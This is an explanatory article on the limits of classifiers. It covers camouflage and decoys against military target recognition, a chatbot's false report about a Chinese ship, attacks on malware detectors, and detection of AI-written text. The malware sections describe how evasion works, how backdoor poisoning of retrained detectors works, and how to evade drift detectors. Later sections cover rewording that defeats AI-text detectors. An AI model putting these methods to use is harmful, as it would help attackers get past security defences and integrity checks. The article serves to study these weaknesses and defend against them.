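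The study also tested radar images, where simulated bright reflections on the vehicles lowered a detector's combined score for finding vehicles and naming their type from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining on such images raised the score to 56. In a test on voice recordings, a computed attack reduced a program's success at identifying speakers from 82% to 70%, while the most damaging of three crude changes to the recording reduced it to 32%.

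Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed attacks for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because an enemy often has cheaper and more effective methods. Russia's painted stripes in Ukraine fit this conclusion. They required only brushes and paint, and as far as outsiders know, the Russians did not use a model to compute them.

The study is less reliable for small attack drones. Its argument about size assumes a distant camera, but a Hornet has to fly right up to its target, so large stripes will eventually be clearly visible in its pictures. The study is also four years old, and its detection models used a design from 2015. Newer models may recognise an unfamiliar truck more easily, though the study provides no evidence for or against this.

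### Tyres, dummies and decoy drones

Photographs from 2023 showed Russian military aircraft parked with car tyres on their wings. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US military's Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. This is better evidence than the experts' comments on stripes, because Moore was in a position to know how such models performed, but she gave no error rates and did not identify the models. Tyres could matter most against a long-range missile that picks out an aircraft by itself at the end of its flight, because there is no pilot to notice the wings underneath.

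Russia also uses decoys that are meant to be recognised as targets. It has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, November 2026) reports on mannequins in trenches, which a recognition system could mistake for real soldiers, leading the attacker to waste ammunition on them.

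If stripes and tyres work, they do so by making a real target look unfamiliar. A good dummy looks like a person, so software that labels it "soldier" has matched the picture to the right category. More training pictures will help only if dummies differ visibly from people. Otherwise the system needs other evidence, such as body heat or movement over several minutes.

A decoy can be worthwhile even if it fools the other side only briefly. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Russia mixes unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukraine. Their radar signature is close to that of the armed drones, they cost less than $10,000 each, and press reports have put them at about half of the drones launched. Suppose a defender who can't tell them apart fires a $500,000 missile at every drone and never misses. Stopping one armed drone then costs $1 million on average, because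 half of the missiles hit decoys. With Ukraine's $2,500 interceptor drones, it costs $5,000. Cheaper interceptors reduce the cost of misclassification without improving classification.

Zhang and colleagues did not study decoys, but they point to a further problem with false positives. Someone has to spend time checking each one, and if there are enough of them, the defender may have to ignore the software altogether. On the other hand, each decoy the defender identifies becomes a labelled example for training.

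Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a company that develops decoys, says he once pretended over the radio to be calling from a trench. Two soldiers soon came out of a bunker there to check, which revealed that the Russians held the position. That deception worked on people, and Maurin acknowledges that the effect of decoys on automated classifiers is his proposal, not an observed result, even though he would profit from claiming otherwise.

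### Errors that no enemy caused

In RAND's Jeep test, one of the three models often labelled the Jeep as a building even without patches. This is a serious error for a targeting system, because a commander may treat a building and a vehicle very differently. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and two had been trained on satellite pictures of towns and suburbs, not deserts. The models still detected an object in most pictures.

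High published accuracies often come from easier tasks than the one a soldier faces. Several research teams have classified ten types of military vehicle in a public collection of radar images with more than 99% accuracy, but each image is cropped so that one vehicle sits in the middle. When Zhang and colleagues placed the same vehicles in wider landscapes, so that the software had to find them first, their detector reached the score of 57 mentioned above. The two figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but the second task is much closer to real use. Neither test shows how accuracy varies between sun, rain and snow, or between a forest and a town.

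In an old story, an army trained a program to recognise tanks and found that it had learned the surroundings in the photographs instead. The AI Incident Database's *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* calls the story "potentially apocryphal", and it is probably a legend. The Jeep in the desert is a documented case of a similar weakness.

As with radar in cars, extra sensors help only if the software combines them properly. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her earlier movement after each change, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. A majority vote between the sensors would not have reliably solved the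 problem, because two of the three failed to identify her correctly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a military system keep tracking an object regardless of its current label.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. The error came from a chatbot that an analyst had asked about the ship's cargo, not from image recognition. But the chatbot was doing a classifier's job, deciding whether the cargo belonged to a dangerous category.

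Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were reportedly in the air. The military called off the operation after officials looked more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the material, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

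CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, so a manifest can be ambiguous, but nobody has said publicly whether that caused this mistake. The second use of AI probably made the mistake harder to catch, because a reader can't tell from a report in the standard format that its central claim rests on one answer from a chatbot.

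The chance that a chatbot's report is correct also depends on how likely the ship was to carry such components beforehand. If one ship in 10,000 carries them, and the chatbot recognises 95% of those cargoes but wrongly reports 1% of the others, fewer than 1% of its reports will be correct. If analysts had good reason to suspect the ship and already put the chance at one in 20, the same report would raise it to 83%. An officer deciding whether to board needs to know that earlier estimate as well as the chatbot's conclusion.

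An enemy could cause such an error on purpose. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* (2026) argues that military systems that mix secret intelligence with commercial and public data are vulnerable to forged documents and synthetic images. It uses the Chinese ship as an example, though no report suggests that anyone planted false information in that case.

### What a human approver can catch

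Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Ukraine's drone strikes are "always authorized by a human", although some experts have suggested that the Hornet could find and strike targets by itself. How well a person can guard against the software's mistakes depends on their role. A pilot who searches the road through the drone's camera can notice a striped truck that the software has missed. An operator who only approves or rejects the software's suggestions can prevent wrong strikes but won't see that truck.

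Human review prevents more wrong strikes when the operator looks carefully. The table uses the earlier example of a road with 10,000 vehicles to compare an operator who rejects 90% of the wrong flags with one who is tired or rushed and rejects only 20%.

| Category used by the software | Civilian vehicles flagged | Approved by the careful operator | Approved by the rushed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
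| Narrow | 95 | about 10 | 76 |
| Broad | 950 | 95 | 760 |

A careful operator using the broad category approves about as many wrong strikes as the software would make alone with the narrow one. Broadening the category to defeat camouflage therefore cancels most of the protection the operator provides. It also raises the number of flags the operator must check from 395 to 1,400, which makes careful checking less likely.

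The public evidence on how military staff treat such suggestions is mostly anecdotal. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology was pressuring analysts to work faster. US officials said there is no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. A source familiar with current policy said there was "no real guidance" on how having a person involved would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. These are the impressions of a few unnamed people, but they are consistent with what happened to the report about the ship, which got past the analyst who had requested it.

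Human review eventually stopped the boarding. The officials had time to look again and could go back to the underlying intelligence. A drone operator may have only a few seconds and the same picture that misled the software. A dummy soldier that fools the classifier may also fool the operator, unless a thermal camera or a longer look supplies different evidence.

An army could measure how well its operators check flagged targets by adding deliberately wrong flags to training exercises and counting how many the operators reject. Repeating the exercise with one, three and ten drones per operator would show how quickly the rejection rate falls, and so how many drones one person can safely supervise.

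## Malware detectors and changing software

Malware is software written to steal data, spy on people or do damage, and antivirus products try to recognise it before it runs. An attacker can alter a malicious program and send out a new copy within seconds, while someone hiding a truck from a drone has to repaint it by hand. Unlike new paint on a truck, a single wrong byte can stop a program from working.

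### How a detector scores a file

Older antivirus products relied on signatures, which are patterns copied from malware that analysts had already examined. A rewritten program may no longer match its signature, so developers also train classifiers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a common type. The paper's code turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers without running it. The numbers describe, among other things, how often each byte value occurs, how random the content looks (encrypted content looks almost perfectly random), details of the digital signature, and whether the file contains any of 76 text patterns that may hint at its behaviour.

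The training algorithm then builds 500 decision trees in sequence, and each new tree tries to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a file x, the detector adds up the trees' outputs:

score = σ( t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t₅₀₀(x) )

where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, the detector caught 94.5% of the malware that appeared in the twelve weeks after its training data ended. A false positive rate of 1% would still be far too high on a computer with 100,000 files, where it would mean about 1,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

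### An altered program still has to run

An attacker can set a pixel to any value and still have an image, but a changed program may stop working. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on attacks that have to produce a real object such as a program. The attacker can make only certain kinds of change, for example adding code but not removing it. The altered program must still do its work and look plausible to an analyst who opens it. The changes must also survive any cleaning the defender does first, such as stripping out code that never runs.

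These constraints make the gradient less useful. It might show that a program would pass if certain features changed by δ, but the attacker has to change the program itself, and no simple procedure turns a list of features back into working software. Code added to produce one feature usually needs other code to support it, which changes further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η, so the detector receives

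features of the altered program = x + δ + η

Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores +2.0. If each harmless-looking feature lowers the score by 0.8, the attacker needs to add three to avoid detection. If the supporting code for each feature also raises the score by 0.3, the attacker needs four, because three would leave the app at +0.5.

Pierazzi and colleagues showed that the constraints can be met automatically. Their program copied working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded DREBIN, a well-known linear detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. In experiments with 170,000 apps, producing one altered app took a few minutes on average. The attackers in these experiments knew everything about the detector, which real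 attackers rarely do.

Requiring a modified program to keep working protects some malware detectors more than others. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a detector that converts each program into a picture and classifies it with an image network. Every attack succeeded when they changed the picture directly with projected gradient descent, but the changed pictures need not correspond to any program that runs. MalGuise, an attack that rewrites the program itself and keeps it working, succeeded only 13% of the time against this detector but more than 90% of the time against one that reads the raw bytes.

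Malware authors can make larger changes than someone attacking a picture, because few people look inside a program file. They face no equivalent of the limit of 8 brightness levels, so they can add a large amount of harmless content. One tool in a 2026 test enlarged its files by more than 1,000% on average.

### Files that every product missed

Joyce and colleagues trained their detector on a collection of files also called EMBER2024. It contains 3.2 million Windows programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents first uploaded between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a website that scans each upload with about 70 antivirus products. The team picked 50,500 files, half of them malicious, from each of 64 weeks. They used the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing.

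The team labelled the files using the products' verdicts. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it when VirusTotal scanned it again at least 30 days after its first upload. They labelled a file malicious if at least five products without business ties to one another flagged it. Some companies license another company's scanning engine, so several detections can come from the same engine. The team discarded all files in between.

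This procedure also let them set aside 6,315 malware files that were unusually hard to detect. No product had flagged these files at first, but they met the standard for malware after a later scan. They tested the detector on these files together with the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test.

| Measure | Ordinary test | Initially undetected malware |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.997 | 0.954 |
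| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.997 | 0.572 |

The first measure is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The detector therefore put 0.3% of such pairs in the wrong order in the ordinary test and 4.6% with the elusive malware, about fifteen times the rate.

The second measure averages precision over all thresholds. Its sharp fall is harder to interpret because half of the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with about 2% in the other. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags about 3,030 harmless files in either test. Its precision in the ordinary test is 99%. In the other test, which has only 6,315 malicious files, precision could not exceed 68% even if the detector caught them all. Part of the fall therefore comes from the smaller share of malicious files, though that share is also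 closer to what most computers encounter.

Unfamiliar malware was easier to detect than elusive malware. Programs that share code or authors form a family, and 75 families in the test weeks had no members in the training data. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.899 on their 2,709 files, although under 1% of the files in that test were malicious. None of these figures cover malware that no product has ever flagged, because the labelling rule counts it as harmless.

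### Decay and late labels

Malware authors keep changing their programs, and legitimate software changes too. This is concept drift, and a detector that never changes gets worse. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues with an Android detector trained on one year of apps. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of malware caught):

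F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. If precision and recall were equal, the detector went from missing 1 malicious app in 100 to missing 24 in 100.

Drift can be slower. Joyce and colleagues' detector held up well for twelve weeks, perhaps because it had learned from 2.6 million recent files. The loss can be severe over several years. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran the 2018 and 2024 versions of the EMBER detector on the same 44,607 malicious Windows programs. The older version caught 42.1% and the newer one 97.6%. The newer version may have trained on some of these files or on close relatives, which would exaggerate the difference.

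Shuffling several years of files before dividing them into training and test sets can hide drift, because the detector learns from programs newer than the ones it is tested on. Alharbi and Syed cite earlier work showing that this inflates results.

Retraining restores much of the lost accuracy, but somebody has to label the new files. An analyst can take a program apart, or run it in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and watch what it does. Neither method can keep up with the hundreds of thousands of new malware samples that appear every day. Waiting for other products to classify the files takes less work but is slow. If labels settle after 30 days and an operator retrains once a month, the newest malware the detector was trained on is between 30 and 60 days old. Operators could use first-day verdicts instead, but those rated all 6,315 elusive files harmless, so the detector would learn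 to let them through.

Li and colleagues tested a system designed to need few labels. It learns from a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones a month, and is trained with a second network so that it represents both groups in the same way. In their data, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the month before. The system caught about 70% of the following month's malware, averaged over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. With fewer than 500 new labels, it was unusable at low false positive rates.

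They then used adversarial training to protect the system against the picture attack and MalGuise. The table gives averages over five monthly updates.

| Training | Small picture attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.2 |
| On altered pictures | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.9 |
| On new malware rewritten by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.8 |
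| On old and new malware rewritten by MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 |

Training against one attack gave no protection against the other. An operator who can use only one defence should probably choose the one in the third row, because MalGuise produces programs that an attacker could use, and this defence barely reduces detection of ordinary malware.

### Poisoning the next update

The attackers in Li and colleagues' study altered only the files under test. Attackers may also be able to corrupt the detector itself when it is retrained, because companies take new examples from public collections to which anyone can upload files.

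Košťál and Jureček simulated a company that labels new files with another classifier's verdicts. They altered malware to look harmless and added it to the training data labelled as harmless, as a fooled classifier would label it. When these mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that got past the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem, as in Kegelmeyer's test with flipped labels.

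Training on the same altered files with correct labels made the detector harder to fool. The detector began to suffer when roughly a fifth of the files had the wrong label. These figures come from a narrow collection of 17 malware families, and a detector trained on it caught only 28% of the malware in a more varied collection. In the varied collection, 72.9% of the altered malware got through before any poisoning.

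An attacker may also be able to poison a detector without any wrong labels. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a company that uses a classifier together with a drift detector, a program that picks out the 500 files least like the training data each time for analysts to inspect. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector leaves it out of those 500.

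The simulated attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models, then used those models to compute one pattern of changes that makes malware look harmless. The attacker added this pattern to harmless programs and submitted them, so the label "harmless" was correct. A classifier retrained on these files may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a program is harmless. The attacker then exploits this backdoor by adding the pattern to malware. For the Windows files, the researchers allowed changes to only 17 of the 2,381 features, because changing the others could break the program.

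Yang and colleagues tested the pattern against the classifier alone, with and without poisoned training data. With small changes to Windows malware, the pattern fooled a clean classifier 77.7% of the time and one trained on data that included 1,000 poisoned files 85.5% of the time. For Android apps, 4,000 poisoned files raised the rate from 72.1% to 87.8%. With larger changes, the pattern fooled even the clean classifier nearly every time, so poisoning could add little.

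The drift detector made the attack less predictable. Larger changes to the malware sometimes made the attack less successful overall, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data and were sent to analysts. Adding more poisoned files could also weaken the attack. One version of the detector, CADE, compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the centre of each category. Its network must be able to rebuild each file from its list, so it has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable, and there was too little room for them all near the centre of the harmless category. In one test with lists of only eight numbers, malware carrying the pattern was on average 1.15 from that centre with 100 poisoned files and 2.33 with 1,000.

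Longer lists, of 128 numbers, showed no such growth for Windows files, and a different drift detector built on an ordinary classifier was much easier to evade. The experiment also favoured the attacker, since every file added in retraining was poisoned. A company that uses a drift detector therefore gets some protection from poisoning, but how much depends on design details that were not chosen for that purpose.

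### What real attackers do

None of these experiments shows that criminals attack detectors in this way. Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no gradient-based attack in a public database of incidents, argue that researchers have been studying the wrong target. Companies defend themselves with whole systems, of which the classifier is only one part. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The upper layers stop large-scale attacks, such as a flood of test messages, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning helps most. The verdict depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer learns little from it. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

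Apruzzese and colleagues also take the attacker's time into account. The winners of the phishing contest described earlier needed the fewest queries but were the last to submit. The third-placed team used nearly twice as many queries but submitted first. A criminal who wants a phishing page online today might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

Reports of "real-world" attacks can also be misleading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics attacked real products without malice, and it isn't clear who would do the same for gain.

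The strongest reply comes from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. In a comment quoted on Apruzzese and colleagues' poster, he wrote that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common mark, rather than computing an adversarial example. Automated tools now do some of that engineering. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker could do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best, but does not test this.

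Košťál and Jureček ran five existing tools on one university server, without using its graphics processors. The tools produced undetected versions of 98.4% of the 18,750 programs that the 2018 detector had caught, and of 92.2% in their second collection. They did not check that the altered programs still worked, so the rates for working programs are probably lower.

They also describe an older tool that learned by trial and error which changes to make. Before the changes, 54 of 65 antivirus products flagged a typical file. After the tool's changes 26 did, and after randomly chosen changes only 16 did. This fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers don't need sophisticated optimisation. It also means that an attacker needs little expertise in machine learning once someone has packaged the tool. That packaging is still unfinished, at least for the academic tools, which froze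 and depended on outdated software. One returned the same output for hundreds of different inputs. Criminals have already paid for a more polished tool against spam filters, the $6,000 kit that rewrites blocked phishing emails.

### Research detectors and commercial products

The 2018 EMBER detector is a convenient target because anyone can download it and query it without limit. Košťál and Jureček also tested their altered files on VirusTotal, where some of the 70 products were highly vulnerable. Most of the ten leading products they chose from an independent laboratory's ratings resisted well. The tools also had little success against the 2024 EMBER detector, even when one of them trained against it directly.

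Leading products probably did better because they combine signatures, several classifiers and other checks, and an attack on one may not affect the others. The products that customers install may be even harder to fool, because the versions on VirusTotal can lack features such as running a suspicious file on the company's servers.

But most of the tools had been tuned against research detectors, and the researchers kept whichever altered version scored lowest on the 2018 detector. The test therefore measured how well attacks developed on other detectors work against commercial products, and a criminal who tested files against one specific product might do better. The developers of MalwareTotal, one of the five tools, had reported success rates of 93% and 99% against two commercial products. Košťál and Jureček had to replace one of its components and retrain it, so their weaker result doesn't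 refute that claim. An office that uses a leading product is safer than the research figures suggest, but the evidence doesn't show how well the product would protect it from an attacker who had bought a copy to test files against.

### Unwanted but legal software

Some programs are hard to label even when an analyst understands every line of their code. A free video player may install a toolbar that shows advertisements and disclose this on the fourth page of its terms. Antivirus companies often call such software "potentially unwanted". One company blocks it, another shows a warning, and a third ignores it because the user agreed to the terms.

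Other programs are harmless or harmful depending on who uses them. A company's technicians use remote-control software to repair employees' computers. A fraudster who claims to be from the bank may talk a victim into installing the same program. The two files are identical, so a detector that examines only the file has to give them the same label.

Published accuracies mostly exclude programs that experts disagree about. Joyce and colleagues discarded any file that one to four products flagged. This is sensible when training a detector, but it removes many of the disputed programs. Their detector classified about 97% of the remaining test files correctly at a false positive rate of 1%. If one file in ten were disputed, and the detector agreed with a given expert on half of those, its accuracy over all files would be about 92%. Better training would not close that gap, because another expert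 would disagree with the new answers.

Malware detectors that agree a file is malicious may still disagree about which malware family it belongs to. Joyce and colleagues used a statistical program to combine the detectors' different family names, and a classifier trained on the results named the right family for only 68% of files. The name affects how a company responds, since ransomware (which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) calls for disconnecting computers at once, while removing an advertising program can wait.

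For legal but unwanted software, a product can abstain by explaining what the program does and asking the user. This works for the toolbar but not for the victim of the supposed bank employee, who is on the phone with the fraudster and will click "allow".

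## Detectors of AI-written text

An analyst who doubts a malware detector can run the suspicious program and watch what it does, but an essay has no behaviour to observe. A detector of AI-written text can use only the words, and a person could have written any of them. Teachers, journals and magazines still use these detectors, and a person whose writing is wrongly flagged may be accused of cheating.

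### Classifiers, predictability and watermarks

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled texts by people and by language models. OpenAI built one in 2019 to recognise the output of its GPT-2 model, by adapting a language network called RoBERTa. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out that such a detector needs further training for each new language model. The commercial detector Pangram is also a trained classifier.

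Statistical detectors need no labelled examples. They measure how easily a language model could have predicted each word, because language models tend to choose words that are probable in their context. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, use the entropy of a text:

entropy = −(1/N) · the sum, over the N words, of ln P(word | the words before it)

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy would be (0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30)/3 = 1.53. Perplexity is e raised to the entropy, here about 4.6, as if the model were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words each time. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies across the text.

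The same entropy cutoff doesn't suit every kind of writing. In a Czech collection of journalism and books, Al Ali and colleagues found an average entropy of 3.30 for human texts and 2.14 for AI imitations. Judging by the spread they report, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would wrongly flag about 2% of the human texts as AI-written. But thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, and the same cutoff would flag about 85% of them.

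A watermark is a pattern that the generator puts into its own text. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret function sorts the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word, and the model favours green words. If the lists are equally long, a person who doesn't know them will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, give or take 7. A model that picks green words 70% of the time will use about 140. The chance that a person would reach 140 by luck is about one in 100 million, whatever their writing style.

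Watermarking can identify text only from models that add a watermark. n8programs makes this point about Google's SynthID Text in the blog post *AI Has an Eye for AI*. Later rewording can also weaken the watermark. And because the watermark shows only that a model chose the words, it may appear in a person's own draft after a model has polished it.

### A limit on every detector, and a reply

Sadasivan and colleagues asked how well even the best possible detector could do. Their answer depends on the total variation distance, TV, between AI text and human text:

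TV = the largest value, over all sets of texts, of [P(an AI text is in the set) − P(a human text is in the set)]

The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probabilities that each source produces a text in the set. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

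The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is here the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. Since the curve can rise no higher than the false positive rate plus TV, and never above 1, the area under it is at most

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2 this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

The bound is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that the total variation distance between human and AI text shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human web text. To make the measurement feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This discards most of the information a detector could use, so the true distance may be much larger.

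Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often examine more than one text. Small differences add up, and the number of texts needed to reach a target AUROC grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) · ln(1 / (1 − target))

Suppose that 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts contain the word "moreover", and that the two sources differ in no other way. The total variation distance between them is then 0.2, and a guess based on one text is right 60% of the time. With 25 texts from the same source, a guess based on whether most of them contain the word is right 85% of the time, and with 101 texts, 98%. In an experiment with simple classifiers, Chakraborty and colleagues raised the AUROC from 73% to 97% by supplying two texts instead of one.

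Their basic result assumes that the texts are independent and all come from one source. This may be roughly true of their example, a social-media account run by a program. A teacher usually has only one essay. Its sentences can be treated as separate samples, but sentences on the same subject depend on each other, so their extended formula requires more of them. If a student wrote four essays and had a model write the fifth, pooling all five would break the single-source assumption and could hide the fifth.

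Neither theorem gives the actual value of TV, but testing a detector can set a minimum for it. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, TV is at least about 0.97 for the kinds of text tested. Some detectors now perform this well.

### Tests on current models

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known authors and on texts by three newer models. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, which covers 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. One of its authors works for Pangram's maker. The ranges in the table show the best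 and worst results across genres and, for missed texts, across models.

| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| | GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| | Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| | RoBERTa (for GPT-2) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
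| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model, received only written instructions and the text. In 2024 this approach barely worked, and OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time.

The commercial detectors clearly outperform the old RoBERTa detector, which many studies still use, but their exact error rates are less certain. Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated their own passages for each detector and genre. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, though it also did well on longer passages with thresholds fixed in advance. Finding no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, and Epoch AI's authors were professionals,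 not students. Desai and colleagues calculated false positives only on English documents because they suspected that some of the others were machine translations.

Detectors are harder to assess on text outside benchmarks, because nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used thresholds that flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. It measured higher rates on real web text, but its counting method overstates them. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 articles human that Pangram had labelled AI. At least one detector was wrong about each of those articles, unless the article was only partly AI-written.

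### After imitation or rewording

Detectors miss more AI text when it departs from a model's usual style. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, they missed between 24% and 29%. The strong results in the table therefore apply to models writing in their default style.

Detection rates fall further for some detectors when software rewords AI text. A post on the forum LessWrong, *one pager brief on pangram labs*, reproduces figures in which GPTZero's detection rate fell from 95.6% to 34.5% after rewording. The rate for an ordinary version of Pangram fell from 100% to 73.1%, while a version built to cope with rewording still caught 93.7%. However, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that rewording cut detection to nearly zero for both companies' products. The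 studies used different texts and detector versions, and a detector trained on the output of some rewording tools may still miss the output of others.

### Which writers get flagged

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which Al Ali and colleagues summarise. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the Chinese students' essays. These essays had low perplexity, meaning that their words were easy to predict, and a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable. According to the doctoral thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors made far more mistakes about the American essays after ChatGPT had simplified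 their vocabulary.

Bias against non-native writers may depend on the language and the detector. Al Ali and colleagues found higher entropy in Czech essays by non-native writers (3.48) than in those by native pupils (3.19), because language models assign low probability to grammatical mistakes and Czech grammar offers many chances to make them. None of the three kinds of detector they tested was systematically biased against non-native writers. One of them, a naive Bayes classifier like the early spam filters, flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It also flagged 80% of the thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, so genre affected its results far more than the writer's first language did.

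Many free detectors still mistake academic English by non-native writers for AI-generated text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 manuscripts from an English editing company, where one of them works. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. After human editors corrected the manuscripts, changing the style but not the authorship, the rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for one detector and fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for another. The study has no native writers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the error comes from writing in a second language. It also left out the leading commercial detectors.

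Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through the old RoBERTa detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap remained when they compared only the first 300 words of longer posts. Such a small gap in an old detector is weak evidence about current products, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on them.

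### When "human or AI" has no answer

In the studies described so far, researchers labelled each text as having one author. But suppose a student writes a 400-word essay and asks a chatbot to improve the English. In the final version, the chatbot has chosen 240 of the words, but the argument is the student's. Whether the essay counts as AI-written depends on whether the label is based on the wording or the argument.

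| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
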